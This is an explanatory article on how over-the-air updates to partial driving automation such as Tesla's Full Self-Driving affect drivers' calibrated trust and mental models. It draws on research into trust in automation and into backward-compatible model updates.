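# Driver trust when over-the-air updates change driving automation

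## Partial automation, software updates and calibrated trust

Partial driving automation is car software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for the car. Some manufacturers can replace this software wirelessly, so the system may change from one day to the next. Drivers learn how far to trust such a system largely by using it, and an update can make part of what they learned out of date. Owners of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) have faced this problem since October 2020.

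One update changed what Tesla's cars did at all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign. According to *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla's letter to owners, the cars could travel through such junctions at up to 5.6 mph before coming to a complete stop. Green Car Reports wrote that they did this only if the driver had the feature on, the car was already below that speed, and the system detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla then announced, in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, that it would remove the behaviour over the air from early February 2022.

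A driver who crosses one of these junctions early every morning may have spent months in a car that slows to a jogging pace and carries on. The morning after an overnight update, the car stops completely at the line, although the junction is just as empty and nothing else has changed. This surprise is mild because the car has become more cautious. If the update had made the opposite change, a driver expecting a full stop would have found the car rolling into the junction.

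### What Level 2 asks of the driver

FSD is a Level 2 system under J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or "partial automation", the system continuously controls both speed and steering under certain conditions, while the driver monitors it and does the rest of the driving, according to the SAE magazine SAE Update (2022). According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people using these features are driving even when their feet are off the pedals, and they "must constantly supervise". The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes this as "You Drive, You Monitor".

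In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 3 system handles the whole driving task, and the person must be available to take over on request. A driver using a Level 2 system cannot wait for a request, because the driver is responsible for noticing problems even though the car may sound a warning.

The level describes who is responsible, but indicates very little about how good the software is. The typical Level 2 system described in SAE Update works in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. FSD is also Level 2, but it attempts most roads, including residential streets, as well as roundabouts, turns and parking. Tesla could improve FSD enormously without changing its level, and no improvement by itself relieves the driver of the duty to watch.

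The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model 3 owner's manual requires drivers to stay ready to take over at all times, and a cabin camera checks that they are paying attention. Pressing the brake, turning the steering wheel or pressing a button on it ends automated driving, which is called a disengagement. Tesla warns that in rare cases the system may fail to slow or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light, and tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue through an intersection.

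That safety instruction is sensible but psychologically hard to follow. A driver who has watched the car handle the same junction two hundred times will automatically form an expectation about the next time.

### Updates and version numbers

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new vehicle software that the car receives wirelessly. Tesla asks owners in its manual to download updates as soon as they become available. Its spring 2026 software added an option to install them automatically, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with ‘Hey Grok’ and more*. Tesla also warns in the manual that FSD may not work exactly as described, depending on factors including the software version.

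Tesla numbers versions of FSD, such as 14.1.5, separately from packages of software for the whole car, and the two are easy to confuse. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla begins the rollout of Cybertruck FSD v14.1.5* (2025) reported that FSD 14.1.5 for the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, came in package 2025.38.8.5, while the other models were getting version 14 in packages from the 2025.32 series. The year at the start of a package number does not reliably date the update. For example, package 2021.44.30.15, which removed the rolling stop, was due in cars in February 2022. Regulators' documents tend to use package numbers, while owners and journalists mostly refer to FSD versions. From here on, "version" means an FSD version.

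The main dates for FSD are these:

- **20 October 2020.** Tesla sends the first owner release, then called FSD Beta, to a limited early-access group. The date comes from the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022); the same release introduced the rolling stop. Loveday (2020), in *Tesla Full-Self Driving Beta Has Arrived*, described the recipients as a handful of "safe" owners and had no idea how Tesla had picked them.
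- **2021 to 2022.** Access widens. In September 2021 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised US owners who had bought FSD a button to request the beta, as Hetzner (2021), in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*, reported. Tesla used a rating of each owner's driving, the Safety Score, to decide who got it. NHTSA put the number of affected beta cars at 53,822 in January 2022. By February 2023 the figure was 362,758, according to Fortune (2023), nearly seven times as many.
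- **Early 2024.** Version 12 reaches owners. It moves the driving to an end-to-end neural network, meaning that one trained system turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration, in place of much of the code that engineers had written by hand.
- **Spring 2024.** Tesla drops "Beta" and renames the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Stumpf (2024), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*, reported the change on 1 April, when Tesla was also giving owners of capable cars a free month of FSD.
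- **October 2025.** Version 14 begins to reach owners. The Cybertruck gets it in early November.
- **21 November 2026.** The first customers receive version 15, with a wider release planned for December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. The first build was 15.0.1, in package 2026.38.6.11, and Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*, found it apparently confined to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada.

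Musk says that version 15 also runs in Tesla's robotaxis, but customers' cars still require a supervising driver, as they have throughout. *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) points out that the release notes do not mention autonomous driving and that customers' cars remain cars with a driver for now. In its standard 2026 wording, which the software tracker Teslascope reproduces, Tesla tells owners that FSD "does not make your vehicle autonomous" and warns them against complacency.

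### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish between trusting a car and letting it drive, which everyday speech treats as much the same thing. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, so a driver who leaves FSD on through a busy junction is relying on it, whether or not they trust it.

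Lee and See connect trust and reliance with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Information and experience shape a person's beliefs about the system. Those beliefs give rise to attitudes, which lead to intentions and then, as far as circumstances allow, to behaviour. An update changes the system, but the driver's beliefs need not change until the driver notices a difference or hears about one. Until then, the driver keeps relying on the car as if it had not changed.

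Trust and reliance are also only loosely linked. A driver may trust the system but leave it off because the trip is short. More worryingly, a driver may rely on a system despite knowing about a fault. In March 2018 Walter Huang, a software engineer, died after his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while running Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system. The car had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips, and Huang had had to take control to stay in lane, according to findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported by ABC7 News. Huang had told his brother about the malfunction and had discussed with a friend how a software patch affected Autopilot's performance, the family's lawyer wrote in an account covered by KQED. Whatever his attitude to the system that morning, he still used Autopilot there,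 and his hands were off the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash.

### Calibration and mental models

Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that a person's trust matches what the automation can do. A well-calibrated FSD driver is fairly relaxed but still watches the road on a quiet street that the current version handles well. The same driver has a foot over the brake before reaching a construction zone, one of the places where Tesla warns that the driver may need to intervene.

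Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities. For example, a driver may check a phone on the way to a red light because the car has stopped at every red light so far. Overtrust can lead to misuse, meaning reliance that the system's abilities don't justify. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

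Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the system can do. Suppose an old software version braked halfway round a roundabout. A driver who still grabs the wheel at every roundabout, three versions after Tesla fixed the problem, undertrusts the car. Undertrust usually leads to disuse, where people give up on automation that would have helped them.

On a Level 2 system, overtrust is more dangerous than undertrust. A driver who overtrusts FSD may stop monitoring the road, which the system depends on the driver to do. Undertrust mostly makes the system less convenient, though grabbing the wheel needlessly carries some risk. Calibrated trust helps a driver judge where trouble is likely and how early to step in, but even a perfectly calibrated driver still has to watch the road.

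A driver's trust rests on a mental model, the driver's working understanding of what the system does, where it fails and what the driver must do. The commuter at the all-way stop had learned, accurately and from months of observation, that the car rolls through if nobody else is there. The update made that rule false overnight. Trust and mental models need separate names because a person can trust a car to roughly the right degree and still be wrong about a particular junction. This driver's overall level of trust may have been about right both before and after the update.

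Lee and See add two finer measures of trust that suit changing software. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. It is poor if a driver's trust barely changes when a new version is much better or much worse. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. A driver with high specificity might trust FSD to keep its lane but doubt it on left turns across traffic. This helps when an update arrives, because an update can improve the turns without changing lane-keeping, or improve one and worsen the other.

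### What an old version can tell a driver about a new one

Just after an update, drivers have no experience of the new version, so they have little choice but to treat their experience of the old one as evidence about it. Carryover here means applying old trust and old expectations to new software. It works well where the update left the car's behaviour unchanged, but badly after a regression, where a later version fails in a situation that an earlier one handled.

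After an update, drivers often cannot tell in which situations their old knowledge of the system still holds. The rolling stop was an easy case, because Tesla changed a specific behaviour and wrote to owners about it. By contrast, Tesla's release notes for version 15, quoted by Faisal, announce an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", which gives owners very little help in working out what they need to relearn.

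How often a behaviour occurs also matters. If an update makes a car halt at all-way stops, the driver can see the change on the first morning. Dangerous failures are rarer, and personal experience is a poor guide to them even within a single version. Tesla claims that version 15 cuts the rate of critical interventions, those needed for safety, by a factor of 25. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has published no starting figure. Faisal cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that the claim would mean roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version.

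If those numbers are right, a driver who covers 1,000 miles a month would meet a critical situation about every two months on the old version and about every four years on the new one. Only 13 months separated the first releases of versions 14 and 15. Even a year without incident is weak evidence that a version is very reliable, although it feels like proof. If such events occur at random, a driver has about a 79% chance of covering 12,000 miles without one when the true average is 50,000 miles between events. The chance is still about 55% when the average is 20,000 miles, which means events are two and a half times as frequent.

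First impressions are even weaker evidence. Nedelea describes a drive of roughly 25 minutes in which Sawyer Merritt, an early user, found version 15 more cautious around pedestrians than version 14. His impression is useful and may well be right, but it cannot show other owners whether version 15 still makes version 14's rarest mistakes or makes new ones.

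## What an update changes in the car

By the time most owners try a new version of FSD, other people have been driving it for days or months. Tesla usually starts with its own employees, who got version 12 in November 2023, about two months before the first customers. Owners with early access come next. Electrek (2026) reported that when Tesla released version 14 Lite, a reduced version for older cars, in June 2026, it began with influencers and drivers with high Safety Scores. EVWire quoted Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI software, as saying that more customers would get it over the next few weeks "based on the feedback".

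The gap between early access and wider release varies a lot. Version 14.3 reached early-access users and then a wider group within the same week in April 2026, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla teases V15 update with 10x larger unsupervised AI system*. The news site Teslarati reported that Tesla began sending out version 11 on 11 November 2022. Musk expected a wider release before Thanksgiving, but most testers waited until the following spring.

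A few days of early access can catch common faults but not rare ones. If a thousand early users each drove 30 miles a day for three days, they would cover 90,000 miles. A failure that happens once every 50,000 miles would turn up about twice, for two different drivers, and either driver might take it for a fluke.

The wider release also comes in waves. *FSD v14.1 Lite Hits HW3 in 2026.21.6* (2026), a post by the accessories seller Basenor, described a fourth wave of one package, in which Teslascope counted about 1,210 more cars in five minutes. Neighbours with identical cars can therefore have different versions for a while. Owners have some influence over when they receive updates. *Software Updates*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, describes a "Standard" setting and an "Advanced" one, which brings more releases sooner. Choosing Advanced does not put the owner in the early-access programme,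 and Tesla does not send updates on request.

### Download, installation and the overnight setting

The car usually downloads an update by itself over Wi-Fi. To install it, the owner touches a clock icon and either starts immediately or picks a time. Installation takes about half an hour, sometimes longer, and nobody can drive the car during that time.

A Tesla owner who likes the current software can postpone an update, but the update screen stays until they install it, and some features may stop working without it. The warranty does not cover harm that results from failing to install an update. After installing one, the owner cannot go back to the old version.

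Since spring 2026, owners have also been able to turn on a setting that makes the car download and install updates automatically. According to the release notes for package 2026.14.3, reproduced by Tessie (2026), an app for Tesla owners, the car installs the updates at 2 a.m. if it is parked at the location saved as home and has more than 10% of its energy left. Tesla's phone app notifies the owner when it schedules an installation.

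This is convenient and gets safety fixes into cars sooner, but it removes a small, useful reminder. An owner who has to touch "Install Now" at least knows that the car is about to change. With the overnight setting, drivers rely on a phone notification and the release notes on the touchscreen to find out, and a partner who takes the car to work the next morning may have seen neither. Other makers also let owners automate part of the process. According to Volvo Cars' *Over-the-air updates*, owners choose at first setup whether the car may download software automatically. If they decline, Volvo asks for consent to download updates.

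Tesla strongly recommends reading all release notes because they may contain safety information or operating instructions, but, like the version 15 notes, they are often vague. The notes for version 14.2.2.5 list better handling of "unprotected turns, lane changes, vehicle cut-ins, and school busses". Drivers can learn from this that the car may now behave differently on a left turn across traffic, but not whether it will go earlier, wait longer or take a different line. Under upcoming improvements, Tesla listed "overall smoothness and sentience", which doesn't help drivers judge when to be ready to brake.

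The first drive after an update can differ even before the car moves. In the same package, Tesla turned off Brake Confirm by default. Drivers had used this step to confirm the start of automated driving by pressing and releasing the brake, but with it off, they only had to tap the screen once.

### Similar cars with different software

The version an owner gets also depends on the car's computer. Tesla calls its two recent generations Hardware 3 and Hardware 4 (HW3 and HW4), or AI3 and AI4. According to Musk, HW3 has only about 15% of HW4's effective memory bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of memory. HW4 owners began downloading version 14 in October 2025 (Electrek, 2025). HW3 owners waited until the following summer for version 14 Lite, which Notebookcheck described as more limited than the version 14.3.4 on newer cars.

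Even among HW3 cars, the release date of version 14 Lite depended on the model and the touchscreen processor. *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X* (Schock, 2026) reports that the Model 3 and Model Y received it in early summer, Model S and Model X cars with AMD processors in September, and those with Intel processors in October. The Intel cars had run version 12 until then. Their version 14 Lite still could not reverse, start from a parked position or offer a choice of where to park, although a Model 3 with the same generation of computer could do all three. Tesla has confirmed that HW3 cars will not get version 15, and has promised hardware upgrades to owners who bought FSD.

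Drivers often can't tell from the package number which FSD version a car will get. Package 2026.21.6 gave HW4 cars version 14.3.7 and HW3 cars version 14.1 Lite, according to Basenor. Package 2026.38.5.1 brought Lite to the old Intel cars, while the similarly numbered 2026.38.6.11 was the first package with version 15. A higher package number also doesn't guarantee a newer FSD version. Version 14.3 arrived in April in package 2026.2.9.6, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. Package 2026.15.7, which Tessie dates to 17 August, contained the older version 14.2.2.5.

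Advice between owners is less reliable when their cars run different versions. If one owner says the new update handles a local roundabout well, that may not be true of another owner's car. A household with a 2021 Model 3 and a 2025 Model Y has the same problem every day, because drivers who switch cars also switch versions.

### What different changes ask of the driver

Release notes group changes by feature, but a grouping based on how each change affects what drivers already know would be more useful to them, because they have to supervise the car.

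When an update adds an ability, the driver has to supervise something they have never seen the car do. Version 14 of FSD let owners choose whether the car parks in a car park, on the street, in a driveway, in a garage or at the kerb, and it added pulling over for emergency vehicles. Drivers who had used only version 13 had no experience of how FSD enters a garage. New abilities are at least easy to notice, so a careful driver can try them somewhere quiet.

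Drivers take longer to learn the limits of a new ability. Nedelea reports that Bike Rack Mode in version 15 lets FSD run with a rack on the tow hitch, but the car will not reverse for the driver at the destination, and the mode turns off backup warnings. A driver who remembers only that FSD now works with bicycles on the back will not know that they have to reverse the car themselves, without those warnings. Merritt, the early user, found another limit while parking. He could see which space version 15 had picked, but tapping a different one did nothing, so he had to switch to manual, select the space and start FSD again.

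An update can also let a familiar system work on more roads. In August 2022 General Motors announced that it would double the network for Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, to about 400,000 miles in the United States and Canada, with over-the-air updates for suitable cars. Most of the added roads were undivided highways. A driver who had learned to trust Super Cruise on interstates knew how it kept its lane and followed traffic, but had never seen it drive beside oncoming traffic without a barrier.

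In December 2025, an update from Rivian, the American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, extended hands-free driving on its newer vehicles from about 135,000 miles of road to more than 3.5 million. At launch, the system did not stop for traffic lights or stop signs. That limit had hardly ever mattered on the highways where owners had become used to driving hands-free.

A change in how the car behaves in a familiar situation is harder to spot, because the driver already has expectations that may now be wrong. BlueCruise 1.2, which Ford announced in 2022 and later sent to existing cars over the air, moves the car slightly away from vehicles in the next lane while staying in its own, as many people do beside a lorry. A driver used to a car that holds the centre of the lane could easily mistake the shift for the start of a steering fault and correct it.

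Tesla's version 11 extended FSD Beta to highways, where it replaced software that was more than four years old. Owners on their usual highway commute were now using a different driving system. According to the release notes published by Teslarati, the new system was less strict about centring the car where a highway splits, and it allowed more abrupt lane changes when the car needed them to stay on its route. Tesla presented both changes as improvements, and they may well have been, but a driver who had learned from the old software that an off-centre car meant trouble had to unlearn that rule.

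Regressions are worse, because the driver relaxes in the places where the car used to perform well. In October 2021, Tesla's version 10.3 produced false collision warnings and sudden braking, and Tesla put its testers back on 10.2 within about a day. A company that knows about a regression before release will normally try to fix it, so release notes rarely warn of one, and owners tend to discover it while driving.

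Finally, an update may remove a function. According to the notes for 14.2.2.5, the right scroll wheel on the steering wheel no longer sets an exact speed offset (how far above or below the limit the car may go). It now switches between Speed Profiles, which run from the cautious "Sloth" to "Mad Max". The profiles also differ in how the car chooses and changes lanes, so a driver who scrolls out of habit to go slightly faster may find that the car starts overtaking.

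Changes to the car's own attention warnings fit less neatly into this list, because they alter how the car supervises the driver.

### Why a better version can be harder to supervise

Suppose a driver's regular routes contain 1,000 recurring situations, such as a particular merge or an awkward left turn. The old version fails in 40 of them, and after a year the driver knows all 40. The new version fails in only 20, half as many, so by any ordinary measure the update is a success. But 15 of those 20 are situations that the old version handled.

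The driver, however, now faces 15 failures in places that seemed safe, up from 0. The driver is still alert at the 40 old trouble spots, although only 5 of them still require it, and is relaxed at the 15 new ones.

How much this matters depends on how much worse drivers are at catching unexpected failures. As an illustration, a driver might miss 1 in 100 expected failures and 1 in 10 unexpected ones. In one pass through all 1,000 situations, that driver would miss an average of 0.4 failures with the old version and 1.55 with the new one, nearly four times as many. If the driver caught unexpected failures as reliably as expected ones, the new version's figure would fall to 0.2, and the update would be a clear improvement. The two versions would be equal if the driver missed about 1 in 43 unexpected failures.

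With the same invented rates, an update that cut failures more than tenfold would help even if every remaining failure were new. Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement in version 15 would be more than enough if it held in the situations a particular driver meets. A smaller improvement might not be enough, and readers cannot tell from an average error rate which failures are new.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of exactly this. Their compatibility score takes the cases that the old version got right and asks what share of them the new version also gets right:

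C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

In the example, the old version got 960 situations right and the new one still handles 945 of them, so the score is 945/960, or about 0.984. An update that also failed in 20 situations, all of them among the original 40 failures, would score 1. Both updates are right 98% of the time, but only the first can surprise the driver by failing in a situation the old version handled.

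The shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which paid online workers played a game with an AI called Marvin, which judged whether box-like objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even, and players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

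Those failures followed a rule, for example that Marvin was wrong about every blue square. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects on their own. Each game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The rule stayed the same for one group of players. Another group got a compatible update, which narrowed the set of objects Marvin got wrong, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. The last group got an incompatible update, which caused errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

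The compatible update improved the players' results, but the incompatible one left them worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80%. They had to learn a new rule and were penalized for mistakes while learning it. Their results dipped after the update and later settled again.

A better Marvin could cost people money. A player who knows the original rule perfectly earns 320 cents per 100 objects by accepting the 80 correct answers and computing the other 20. In the extreme case, the improved Marvin's 15 remaining errors all fall among the 80 answers that the player still accepts. The player then earns 260 cents from 65 correct answers and loses 240 on the 15 wrong ones, so income falls from 320 cents to 20.

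Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla's over-the-air Autopilot updates as a similar case, but a game about boxes can't show how large the effect is in a car. It probably exaggerates some things and understates others. Players decided whether to accept Marvin's answer for each object, and could safely ignore Marvin when they didn't accept it. A Level 2 driver has to watch continuously, even where the car is trustworthy, and a driver who does so may catch a new failure without having predicted it.

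On the other hand, Marvin's players found out after every object whether they had been right, and they had 75 rounds to adjust. Drivers get far less feedback. A turn may go well by luck, and the most dangerous failures are too rare to learn from. The software also keeps changing. Version 14.3 arrived in April 2026, and by August some owners were receiving 14.3.7.

The pattern of errors matters too. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned an AI system's failures more easily when the rule was short and the errors were not random. A rule such as "it fails on blue squares" is easy to remember. A neural network that drives from camera images may sometimes fail at one junction when the sun is low and a van is parked on the left. If an update removes the simple, regular failures and leaves the irregular ones, the car improves but its failures become harder for the driver to predict.

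### Can developers avoid new errors?

Incompatible updates are common in machine learning because ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay credit, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements performed better every time, but they got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases their predecessors had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40).

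Their remedy changes what the training process penalizes. Normally a model has a loss L, a number that grows as its predictions get worse, and training tries to make it small. They added a second term:

new loss = L + λ × D

Here D, which they call dissonance, is the new model's loss on only the examples that the old model got right. The weight λ sets the extra penalty for a new error. When λ is zero, training ignores the old version, and raising it pushes the new version to stay correct where the old one was. In their tests, developers could gain a fair amount of compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

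They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, which worked less well, partly because the new model copied the old one's mistakes. Tesla uses a related technique, distillation, for version 14 Lite, in which the HW3 software learns from the HW4 version 14. HW3 owners had never driven that version. Imitating it may make HW3 cars drive more like newer ones, but it does not in itself preserve what version 12 did well on an owner's commute.

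Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, later used the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and trained image classifiers to produce fewer of them. The 15 new failures in the example above are negative flips, so the negative flip rate is 1.5% of all situations. The compatibility score uses the same 15 cases but divides by only the situations that the old version handled.

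Neither number necessarily matches what a particular driver experiences. Bansal and colleagues distinguish a globally compatible update, which adds no errors anywhere, from a locally compatible one, which adds no errors where a given user had rightly trusted the system. An update that makes the car worse at roundabouts won't surprise a driver who always takes over at them or whose town has none.

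*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) took up this idea by fitting the penalty for new errors to each user. In one set of tests, the best personalized variant improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the gain ranged from large for some users to hardly any for others, with a spread of 17 percentage points around that average.

A carmaker would find this hard to copy because it would have to train and test different driving software for different owners. It could more easily record the situations that the old version handled and check each new version against them before release. The check would catch regressions only in recorded situations. The carmaker could also use the results to tell owners which situations the new version handles worse, which an average miles-per-intervention figure cannot show.

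## Why trust carries over between versions

Most psychological accounts describe trust in automation as a judgement that people adjust with each new experience. An overnight download gives the driver no new experience, so trust in the old version carries over to the new one.

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, distinguish the trust people have before they use a system (initial learned trust) from the trust that develops as they watch it in different situations (dynamic learned trust). Initial trust comes from manuals, the media and other people. An update makes the two hard to tell apart. What a driver learned by using version 14 is only background information about version 15, like a friend's account of a similar car, but it still feels like first-hand experience.

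Trust also settles quickly. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They had all read about the system in the owner's manual, but limits they never encountered on the road dropped out of their mental models. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, as well as by time or distance. By that measure, someone who has driven 10,000 miles on motorways may still have little experience in town.

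### Lee and Moray's equation

In 1992 the researchers John Lee and Neville Moray worked out how trust changes from one moment to the next. People ran a simulated pasteurization plant and repeatedly rated their trust in it. Sometimes a control developed a fault, so that the operator asked for one setting and the plant delivered another. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce the equation that fitted the ratings:

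T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and P is performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, from 1 (a 15% error) to 4 (a 35% error), or 0 if there is no fault. The label t means the current step, and t−1 means one step earlier.

The first term is the carryover, which means that just over half of any difference in earlier trust remains at the next step. The terms for the earlier fault and earlier performance have the opposite signs to their current counterparts because earlier trust already reflects that fault and performance.

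Suppose a fault of size 3 appears once and performance stays the same. Trust drops by 2.2 points immediately. It is still about 0.4 points below normal at the next step, then 0.2, then 0.1. If the fault persists, trust settles about 3.1 points lower. Lee and See describe the same pattern and say that trust has inertia. Trust falls and recovers after a passing failure, while a lasting one keeps lowering it until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

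Moray told Raeth and Reising that including more than one previous step did not improve the fit. Older history still has an effect because it is part of earlier trust, but that effect fades fast. If two people start 4 points apart in trust and then have identical experiences, the equation predicts that they will be only about 0.24 points apart after five steps.

Carryover between versions of FSD should therefore be brief, and in one sense it may be, but drivers get less evidence of performance than the plant's operators, who could see at every step how well the plant was doing. On most drives, a driver sees no critical failure, whether the version fails every 500 miles or every 50,000. F is zero in both cases, so the equation gives both versions the same trust. In a car, old trust probably lasts mainly because new evidence is so scarce.

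The coefficients are specific to the simulated plant. Lee and Moray's participants were inexperienced, the simulation ran slowly, and nobody was in danger. It is also unclear whether one "step" in driving would correspond to a junction, a drive or a week.

Distrust can last even longer because, as Lee and See point out, people can observe automation that carries out actions only while they are relying on it. This may be one reason why trust does not fully recover when a faulty system improves. A driver who stopped using FSD at roundabouts two versions ago has no experience of how the current version handles them, however many miles they drive.

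According to research that Lee and See review, trust holds up better when a system starts reliable and gets worse than when it starts unreliable and improves. Two owners with identical cars may therefore trust version 15 to different degrees if one started with the rough 2021 beta and the other with version 14.

### What an update leaves in place

Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and how they meant it to be used.

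An update barely changes the system's purpose. The car has the same badge and button, and the company still says the system is meant to drive almost anywhere under supervision. The process, or how the system works, can change completely. Version 12 was still called FSD Beta, but it replaced much of the hand-written code with a trained network, so a driver who had reasoned that "engineers told it to stop at the line" lost the basis for that reasoning. The driver's past observations of the system's performance also stop being direct evidence, because they describe the earlier software.

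Drivers can't see how the automation works, so they infer it from how it performs. Lee and See note that people also infer how well a system will perform from what it is for. In one experiment they cite, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a good deal of faith in it before they had seen it do anything. A driver with a new version is in much the same position, knowing what the system is for but not yet having seen that version drive.

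Trust of this kind may be less stable than it feels. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it is based on several kinds of information, but can be volatile when it is based on only one. If that also applies to updates, a driver who trusts a new version mostly because of its name and the company's intentions could lose that trust abruptly at the first bad mistake. A driver who has also seen the new version handle a hundred junctions would probably take the mistake more calmly.

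Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows changes in the automation's capability over time. Trust with high temporal specificity follows changes from moment to moment, while trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes and so lags behind. A driver with low temporal specificity bases their trust in "FSD" on a sort of average of every version they have used. With several releases in a year, that driver's trust may never catch up with the software in the car.

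### Malfunctions and advance information

Two simulator experiments in Germany tracked people's trust during their first drive in an automated car. The car drove along a motorway and overtook by itself. It was a Level 3 system, so participants could play a game on a tablet while it drove. The researchers paused the drive after each overtaking manoeuvre and asked people to rate their trust in the car from 1 to 7.

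The first experiment had 31 participants. For 15 of them, the car never malfunctioned, and their average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over seven manoeuvres. For the other 16, the car malfunctioned about halfway through the drive, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but recovered to 5.74 one manoeuvre later and ended at 5.99. The final difference between the groups was not significant.

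The car also prompted everyone to take over driving, which is normal for a Level 3 system. The first prompt lowered trust only briefly. After another prompt late in the drive, trust was still falling in both groups at the last measurement.

The second experiment had 47 participants. The researchers told about half of them in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and let them experience one during practice. When the malfunction came in the main drive, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people who had not received this information. Among those who had, it went from 5.75 to 5.67, which was not a significant drop. The information did not significantly lower initial trust (5.19 with it, 5.33 without).

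This suggests that a company can tell drivers about a weakness without scaring them off, which supports making release notes franker, but the evidence is thin. The two groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's dip in trust separately, not whether one dip was larger than the other. The informed participants had also practised, so a written explanation alone might have less effect.

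A bigger problem in applying these results to updates is that the experiments measured how much people trusted the car, not whether they were right to. Trust that recovers after one good manoeuvre is fine if the malfunction was a one-off, but would be a mistake after a regression, because the fault is still there. The simulated car also announced its failure and stopped safely, whereas a Level 2 car may do neither.

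### Trust transfer between tasks

Experiments on trust transfer test whether people's trust carries over from one task or system to another. Most keep the system the same and change the task, whereas an update changes the software while the driver's commute stays the same.

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested 32 people with a household robot and with an automated car in virtual reality. In the driving part, participants watched the car attempt two similar tasks, such as merging into a lane or parking. The car either succeeded at both or failed at both. Participants then rated how much they trusted it to do three tasks they had not seen it do.

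Participants' trust changed most for tasks of the same type as those they had watched, but it also changed somewhat for the other type, so watching the car park itself affected trust in its handling of junctions. After a success, people's trust in the car on an easier task differed from their trust on the task they had seen by an average of 1.25 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. Someone who has watched the car manage a busy roundabout will readily trust it on an empty one, but someone who has only seen it manage an empty roundabout will trust it much less readily on a busy one.

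If trust transfers more strongly between things that seem more alike, it should transfer very strongly across an update, because the junction, the car and the screen all look the same before and after. Soh and colleagues did not test updates, however, and their participants averaged about 24 years old and saw only two demonstrations each.

Older experiments on industrial plant control found that trust carried over much more narrowly. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. That is sensible when the controllers are separate. Drivers have a harder judgment to make when one trained network does all the driving, because a mistake on a left turn may or may not mean that lane changes are also unreliable.

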